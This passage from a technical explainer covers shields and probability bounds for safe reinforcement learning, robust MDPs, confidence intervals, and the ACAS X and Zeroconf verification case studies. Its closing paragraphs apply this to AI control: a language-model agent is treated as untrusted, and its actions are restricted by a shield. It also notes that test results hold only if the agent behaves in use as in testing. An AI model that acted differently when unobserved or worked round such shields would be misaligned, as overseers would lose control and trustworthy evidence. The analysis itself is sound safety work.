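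The agent learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. The researchers compared the shielded version with plain PPO and two algorithms for constrained problems. PPO-Lagrangian adds a penalty for cost and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within a limit.

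The shielded agent stayed within the threshold during and after training in all six environments. In the four grid environments other than Pac-Man, it reached or nearly reached the maximum reward of 1. In media streaming, its average reward improved but stayed below zero, as expected, because more safety there means more interruptions.

The shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO in most environments, and much more slowly in the two bridge environments, where the fastest way to the goal leads straight past the lava. Plain PPO found this route immediately, whereas the shielded agent had to find the bridge or a longer way round. It still needed at most 100,000 steps in every environment.

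PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety constraint, but they received significantly less reward than the shielded agent in all the case studies. To test whether the tight thresholds caused this, the researchers repeated some of the experiments with a threshold of 0.5 and only three runs per configuration. Neither algorithm converged within a million steps in either bridge environment or the second colour bomb environment. In media streaming and the first colour bomb environment, CPO came close to the best policy, though much more slowly than the shielded agent, and PPO-Lagrangian did not converge.

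The comparison favors the shield, which started with the exact probability of every dangerous transition, whereas PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn about danger from experience. This knowledge may account for most of the shield's higher reward. PPO-Lagrangian also began every experiment with a penalty weight of 10, and a different setting might have improved its results. For media streaming, the paper lists a cost limit of 0.01 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO but a threshold of 0.001 for the shield. If both figures are right, the two algorithms earned less reward even with a looser limit.

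The measured safety adds little to what the theorem already establishes. In media streaming, one training run has 625 episodes, so an agent with a risk of 0.003 per episode, three times the threshold, would still have a 15% chance of completing a run without an unsafe episode. Episodes also end after a fixed number of steps, while the theorem covers any number of steps. The simulations could reveal a gross programming error or a shield so restrictive that the agent learns nothing, but neither appeared. Errors in the transition probabilities would not show up, because the simulator uses the same probabilities as the shield.

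### Does the shield scale better than linear programming?

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present their method as more scalable than approaches based on linear programming, but they did not run a linear program for comparison. Their claim combines the separate problems of computing the bound on β and finding a policy with a high reward.

For the first problem, solver benchmarks generally favour value iteration and its guaranteed variants, although the order can reverse on models with many restarts. The six environments are too small to add much evidence. A bridge environment needs an LP with at most 400 variables and 1,600 inequalities, and even the Pac-Man abstraction needs only about 100,000 variables. The shield also does not depend on value iteration and would work equally well with an inductive bound from an LP solver.

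The stronger argument for the shield is that it avoids solving an LP for the reward. With separate visit counts for each step, that LP has up to 400 × 4 × 600 = 960,000 variables for a bridge environment. For Pac-Man, it would have 500 million variables on the abstraction alone. It would also need separate states for each combination of remaining coins, which would multiply the number of states by a huge factor. The shield needs only the abstraction, and the neural network handles the coins without listing their combinations.

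Unlike an LP, PPO does not guarantee that its policy earns the maximum reward. The agent also has to choose a budget for every possible next state, so its task gets harder when actions have many possible outcomes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the larger sets of states and actions may slow learning. In the grid environments with a maximum reward of 1, we can see that the agent came close to the best possible result. In media streaming, the best achievable reward is not obvious, but an LP with 462 × 2 × 40 = 36,960 variables could have computed it.

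## When the probabilities are estimated: learned models and real systems

The bounds computed so far describe models. The delivery robot's β of 0.05 follows from the probabilities that its designer wrote down, and a real robot may fall more often. For the bound to hold for a real system, four things must be true:

- Every event that the designer wants to prevent leads to a state labelled unsafe.
- The current state and action contain everything that affects the probabilities of the next state.
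- These probabilities are correct, and stay correct while the system is in use.
- The system carries out the policy that the analysis assumed.

A small error in one probability can change the answer a lot. Suppose the ramp is more slippery than the designer thought, so that each crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.06 instead of 0.03, and in a delivery with probability 0.54 instead of 0.57. "Always detour" now has a risk of 0.06/0.6 = 0.10, the same as the short route, and β doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. The robot crosses the ramp 5/3 times per errand on average, so an extra 0.03 per crossing adds 0.05 to the risk.

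Models with many restarts are far more sensitive. In the two-chain model with n = 20, the best policy visits the start about 350,000 times per run on average. If each move from the start also had a one-in-a-million chance of leading straight to the unsafe state, β would rise from 1/3 to about 1/2.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A robust MDP replaces each transition distribution with a set of possible distributions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe it as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary then picks a distribution from the set for that state and action. A policy meets a threshold only if it does so whatever the adversary picks. In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution in which each transition probability lies between its lower and upper limits. Baier and colleagues trace this model to the interval Markov chains that Jonsson and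 Larsen introduced for specifying probabilistic systems.

Let 𝒫(s, a) be the set for action a in state s. The worst-case version of β satisfies:

- β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe;
- β(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over distributions μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(t)·β(t), if s is not unsafe.

As before, β is the least non-negative solution. If one update of this equation increases none of the values assigned to the states, those values are an inductive upper bound for every MDP in the set.

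In an interval MDP, the inner maximum is easy to find. Each next state first gets its lowest permitted probability. The remainder is then assigned to the next states from highest β to lowest, with each getting as much as its upper limit allows. Suppose the ramp's fall probability lies between 0.02 and 0.04, its return probability between 0.37 and 0.43, and its delivery probability between 0.54 and 0.60. The lower limits add up to 0.93. Of the remaining 0.07, 0.02 goes to falling and 0.05 to returning, because every return is another chance to fall. This raises the fall probability to 0.04 and the return probability to 0.42. If the short route's risk is exactly 0.10, the worst-case β is 0.04/(1 − 0.42), or about 0.069, so some policy meets p = 0.07 for every distribution within the ranges.

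The adversary picks the transition probabilities separately in every state, which is too pessimistic when a single cause affects several transitions. Suppose that on cold days the ramp's fall probability is 0.06 and the short route's is 0.05, while on warm days they are 0.03 and 0.10. A robot with a thermometer can always keep its risk at 0.05. Without one, it can choose at random between the routes at the start and have a risk of 0.075 on either kind of day. An interval MDP gives a β of 0.10 because it lets the adversary combine the cold-day ramp with the warm-day short route. Parametric MDPs keep the link between transitions by writing their probabilities as formulas in shared unknowns, but Baier and colleagues report results only for models of about 100,000 states with two to four unknowns.

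### How much data a range needs

Suppose an engineer watches 100 crossings of a ramp and sees no fall. The estimate from counting is 0, but a ramp with a fall probability of 0.03 would produce such a record about once in 21 attempts. A confidence interval accounts for this. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which contains the true probability with a confidence of at least 1 − τ. After n trials without a failure, its upper limit is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n). For n = 100 and τ = 0.05, the limit is about 3.6%. (A one-sided limit would be 3.0%, but the two-sided formula reserves half of τ for errors in the other direction.)

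With 1,000 crossings and 30 falls, the interval runs from 0.020 to 0.043. If the return probability is known to be 0.4, the worst-case β is about 0.071, just too high for p = 0.07. About 1,100 crossings with the same share of falls would be enough.

The guarantee holds only if every transition's interval contains the true probability. If each of ψ intervals fails with probability at most τ, the probability that at least one fails is at most ψ·τ. Setting τ to 0.05/ψ therefore gives at least 95% confidence in the whole model. The table shows how this choice of τ affects the upper limit on the probability of a transition that never occurred in the data.

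| Transitions in the model | Confidence for each | Limit after 100 trials | Limit after 20,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.6% | 0.018% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 10.1% | 0.053% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999995% | 16.1% | 0.087% |

The limits grow slowly because they depend on the logarithm of ψ. Having a thousand times as many transitions reduces precision by much less than a factor of ten.

No amount of data brings the upper limit down to 0, so counting can't show that a transition is impossible. An action that has always worked might still have a tiny probability of leading straight to an unsafe state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. If the lower limits of the observed transitions add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is less than p_min, so there can't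 be another transition. For an action with a single observed result and τ = 0.05, excluding a second result takes 368 trials if p_min is 0.01, but about 36,900 if it is 0.0001. p_min has to come from outside the data, and for rare accidents it may be the hardest number to justify.

A confidence level and a threshold are also different kinds of guarantee. Suppose a shield built from data guarantees p = 0.01 with 95% confidence. In up to 5% of cases, the data are misleading and the risk could be anything, so the overall probability of an unsafe run is only guaranteed to be at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06. Misleading data also affect every run with that shield. An engineer with a strict threshold therefore needs a stricter confidence level too, which takes fairly little extra data because the amount required also depends on τ only through its logarithm.

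### A shield built from samples

In June 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combined these intervals with the risk-budget shield for known models. The average of the agent's declared budgets must now stay within its current budget for every distribution in the set.

They prove that the shield always leaves the agent a permitted choice, and that every policy obeying it meets the threshold against every adversary. If the true transition probabilities lie within the learned intervals, these policies also meet the threshold in the unknown MDP. The safety guarantee therefore has the same confidence level as the intervals.

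Their other theorems limit how much reward is lost by using the shield. Let d be the largest gap between the inductive upper bound and the exact worst-case β, let b be the bound at the initial state, and let ε = d/(d + p − b). With rewards of at most Z per step and a discount factor γ, the loss compared with the best safe policy of the robust MDP is at most 2Zε/(1 − γ). This limit is zero when β is computed exactly, but it can be very loose when β is approximated. With b = 0.058 and p = 0.07, the robot has ε = 0.4, so for γ = 0.9 the formula allows a loss of 8, although the robot can earn at most 1 and actually loses about 0.004. For an unknown MDP, the limit has further terms that shrink as the intervals narrow. On an abstraction, these theorems also need the condition on histories described earlier.

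The experiments use three environments in two variants each.

| Environment | States seen by the shield | Permitted probability of violation |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, limit on fast-rate use | 1,040 | 0.5 |
| Media streaming, random danger level | 2,222 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb | 225 | 0.5 |
| Colour bomb with a rescue rule | 4,950 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | 4,624 | 0.05 |
| Pac-Man with slips | 4,624 | 0.5 |

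The rescue rule lets the agent touch a bomb if it gets to a medic within ten steps and stays there for one more step. A 22-state automaton tracks this, which is why there are more states.

Before training, the program drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action from a simulator. For the 225-state grid with five actions, 20,000 samples each comes to 22.5 million simulated steps. The researchers then compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, and one used point estimates (the observed frequencies). The other two used intervals, one with a known list of possible transitions and the other with only an assumed p_min.

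The shields with point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently violated the threshold when they had few or a moderate number of samples. For example, if the robot's true fall probability is 0.03 per crossing, it has a 22% chance of not falling in 50 crossings. If that happens, the shield estimates the detour's risk as zero and, for p = 0.07, lets the robot take the short route with probability 0.7 at the start. The true risk of that policy is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.085.

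Both interval shields satisfied the threshold in the measurements. With few samples, they restricted the agent more than necessary, which kept the risk well below the permitted level and reduced the reward. In some cases, such as Pac-Man with slips, the probability ranges were so wide at first that no shield existed for the threshold. With more data, the rewards came close to those of the shield built from the true probabilities.

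The safety measurements are much weaker evidence than the theorems. Each satisfaction rate is an average over three random seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes per seed. Even if all 45 episodes had no violations, the violation probability could be up to 0.079 at 95% confidence, too high to confirm thresholds of 0.05 or 0.01. The test is more informative in the other four environments, which permit violations in half of all runs, but few designers would accept such a threshold. Small samples also weaken the case against point estimates in Pac-Man, since a policy with a risk of exactly 0.05 has a 54% chance of at least one violation in 15 episodes.

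The implementation is also simpler than the shield in the theorems. It raises the budgets of all the next states by the same amount, instead of letting the agent divide its spare budget among them. This is still safe but may exclude the policy with the highest reward.

### Learning the probabilities while acting

A simulator that can start in any state makes sampling easy, but a robot in a real building can't try every action in every place before it starts work. In their August 2026 paper on adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible and learns their probabilities during training. Every 1,000 episodes, a program updates the estimates and computes a new shield.

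Their shield normally permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. It is memoryless, so the limit of 0.05 applies to each decision afresh. Three further features prevent it from guaranteeing a threshold for the whole run:

- If no action is safe enough, the shield permits every action within 0.01 of the safest. Early in training this is the usual case, because with so little data every action looks dangerous.
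- At each step, the agent ignores the shield with probability 0.05 and picks at random from all actions. In a 100-step episode, this happens at least once with probability 99.4%.
- The default intervals come from an updating rule that converges to the true probabilities but gives no confidence level for finite data.

Without the random actions, a shield based on worst-case estimates would keep blocking actions with little data, so the agent would never collect the data that could show them to be safe. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

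They also tested intervals with a proper confidence level, based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same width whether failures are common or rare, so after 100 trials without a failure, its upper bound on the failure probability is still 13.6%, compared with 3.6% for Clopper-Pearson. Most of the important events in safety models are rare, so the choice of interval can matter more than the choice of shield.

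The adaptive shield helped most where the unshielded agent was often unsafe. In an environment with checkpoints near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with one. In a simple aircraft-avoidance environment, the final shielded policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the limit of 5% for a single decision. Changing how often the shield was updated gave values from 7.0% to 12.9%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent soon finds a mediocre route and visits it often, which narrows the probability intervals along that route. The worst-case shield then favors this route over safer ones that the agent has barely tried.

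### A near miss between aircraft

Large aircraft carry systems that tell the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. ACAS X, the successor to the current system TCAS, derives its advice from an MDP. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) computed the probability that a published early version of ACAS X fails to prevent a near miss.

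The model starts 40 seconds before two aircraft reach the same horizontal position. A state records the time left, the height difference, both climb rates, the last advice and whether the pilot is following it. A state is unsafe if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when they reach the same horizontal position. Dividing the height difference and climb rates into steps gives 4,815,720 states at the original resolution and 535,756,520 at a finer one.

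The advice follows a fixed table, so the analysis computes the reach probability of one policy instead of β. After the first advice to climb or descend, the modeled pilot starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second. From the worst starting state, the reach probability is 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. If the pilot always reacts at once, it is 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times smaller. Almost the whole computed risk therefore depends on the assumption about how quickly pilots respond, and a designer who wanted to improve the estimate should study pilots before refining the grid.

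The grid also has an effect. The table gives the probability of a near miss for the same controller, averaged over random starting states.

| Evaluation | States | Probability of a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medium grid | 36 million | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fine grid | 1.07 billion | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation without a grid, 38.8 million runs | – | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |

The coarser grids overestimate the risk here, which is the safer direction, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou caution that this is not guaranteed in general. They also found that the ranking of two controllers can change with the resolution, and they recommend comparing controllers by simulation as a final step. The simulation uses the same equations for aircraft and pilots as the grid models, so its agreement with them supports the discretisation but does not test the equations.

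A finer model can produce a worse controller. When the researchers recomputed the advice on finer grids but kept the original weights on near misses and alerts, the new controllers gave fewer alerts and had significantly more near misses. The optimisation minimises a weighted sum of the two, and better information let it reach a lower total by trading more near misses for fewer alerts. A threshold on the reach probability would have ruled this out.

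PRISM could load a simplified version of the model, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou gave up on the analysis after ten minutes and wrote their own program. Time only moves forward in the model, so the program keeps the values for one second at a time, which cuts memory use to 2.5%. It also recomputes transition probabilities instead of storing them.

The model leaves out horizontal manoeuvres and any third aircraft. The intruder's climb rate changes at random, regardless of what the other aircraft does. The starting states make a collision likely, so the results are probabilities per dangerous encounter and give little information about the risk per flight.

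### Two devices with the same address

When a printer or laptop joins a small network without a central server, it can use the Zeroconf protocol to choose its own address. It picks one of 65,024 addresses at random and sends four messages, called probes, to check whether another device already uses that address. If no device replies that it does, the new device announces the address twice and starts to use it. If messages are lost, two devices can end up with the same address.

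PRISM's *IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol*, a case study from the model checker's developers, labels a state unsafe if the new device has started to use an address that is already taken. With four probes, the version that keeps old messages in the device's buffer has 307,768 states. The choices left open include how long each message takes, up to one second, and whether the device defends its address or gives it up when another device objects to its announcement. PRISM computes both the minimum and maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state. The maximum is the relevant value for a network operator, who controls few of these choices.

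With 1,000 devices on the network, the newcomer picks a taken address with probability 1,000/65,024, or about 0.015. If each message is lost with probability 0.1, a probe and its reply both arrive with probability 0.81, so all four probes fail with probability 0.19⁴, or about 0.0013. In roughly one in 50,000 first attempts, therefore, the newcomer picks a taken address and the probes fail to detect the conflict. The announcements can still reveal some of these conflicts.

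Some of the model's simplifications are harmless. For safety, it only matters whether an address is fresh, taken or already given up by the device, so three abstract addresses replace the 65,024 real ones. A theorem also shows that counting time in whole seconds preserves the reach probabilities of the continuous-time model. Other simplifications are assumptions about networks: only one device joins at a time, the others never give up their addresses, there are no routers, and messages are lost independently of each other. Interference that blocks all messages for ten seconds would block all four probes, so the factor of 0.0013 would no longer apply.

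The case study also contains an error that a solver cannot detect. Its stated assumptions give the probability of picking a fresh address as (8,128 − N)/8,128 for N devices, but the model divides by 65,024. A model rebuilt from these assumptions would make a conflict eight times as likely.

### Disputes over the model and the label

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer object that existing analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restrict how the intruder may fly, which limits what those analyses guarantee in real encounters. A confused pilot might make the worst possible move, which is rare in a model where the intruder changes its climb rate at random.

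One reply is to let an adversary choose the intruder's manoeuvres, as the word "games" in Cleaveland and colleagues' title suggests. In an MDP, this gives the same equation as a robust MDP, with a minimum over the advice and a maximum over the manoeuvres. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also planned to add a "reasonably adversarial" intruder. The word "reasonably" matters because an intruder that tries to collide may succeed whatever the advice, and then no useful threshold can be met. Someone still has to decide which manoeuvres to include, and a wider set makes the bound more credible but harder to satisfy.

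Another reply is to test the system outside the model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near miss by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS on large sets of encounters. This is good evidence that ACAS X is an improvement. RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted it as the next standard in September 2018. But the size of the improvement varied threefold between datasets, which is a reason to be cautious about a precise probability from any single model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) analyses neural networks loosely based on the vertical logic of ACAS X. It builds some robustness into its transition model and states that its guarantees depend on the assumed dynamics.

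Labels are harder to test than probabilities, because data about labelled events can't reveal a missing label. The delivery robot's bound covers falls but not the robot knocking somebody over. Even aircraft experts use different definitions. The 2021 work defines a near miss as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 100 feet of vertical separation at the same time. An intruder that passes 300 feet to one side at the same height meets that definition, but the 2014 model cannot represent it.

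Defenders of the method can answer that the unsafe label may be deliberately broad. If the definition of a near miss covers every collision, a bound on the probability of a near miss is also a bound on the probability of a collision, even though most near misses are not collisions. However, a system that must avoid more states has to intervene more often, and the early ACAS X controller already issued about 0.63 alerts per modelled encounter.

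A formal model also lets engineers examine behaviour that the original objective ignored. von Essen and Giannakopoulou noticed that the controller gives no advice in some states where a near miss is already likely. They expressed this as a new property and found that its probability was at most 0.3% from any starting state. The check depended on someone noticing something odd in a plot of the controller.

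The same two objections apply to proposals for AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. In an MDP, the world model is the transition probabilities, the specification is the unsafe label with its threshold, and the proof is a certificate such as an inductive upper bound. The proof holds relative to the world model, so a certificate can be valid even if the model or the specification is wrong.

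For an agent built on a language model, the full state would include the text the agent has read and written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. An engineer can avoid modelling the text by treating the language model as an untrusted agent and describing only its surroundings, such as the files it can change and the payments it can make. The engineer can then compute the maximal reach probability or use a shield to restrict the agent's actions. This still requires a model of what each action does, which is plausible for a payment but much harder for running a program that the agent has just written.

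Counting unsafe events in complete test runs, as in the simulations described earlier, needs no model. But the result applies only to tasks drawn the same way as the test tasks, and only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.
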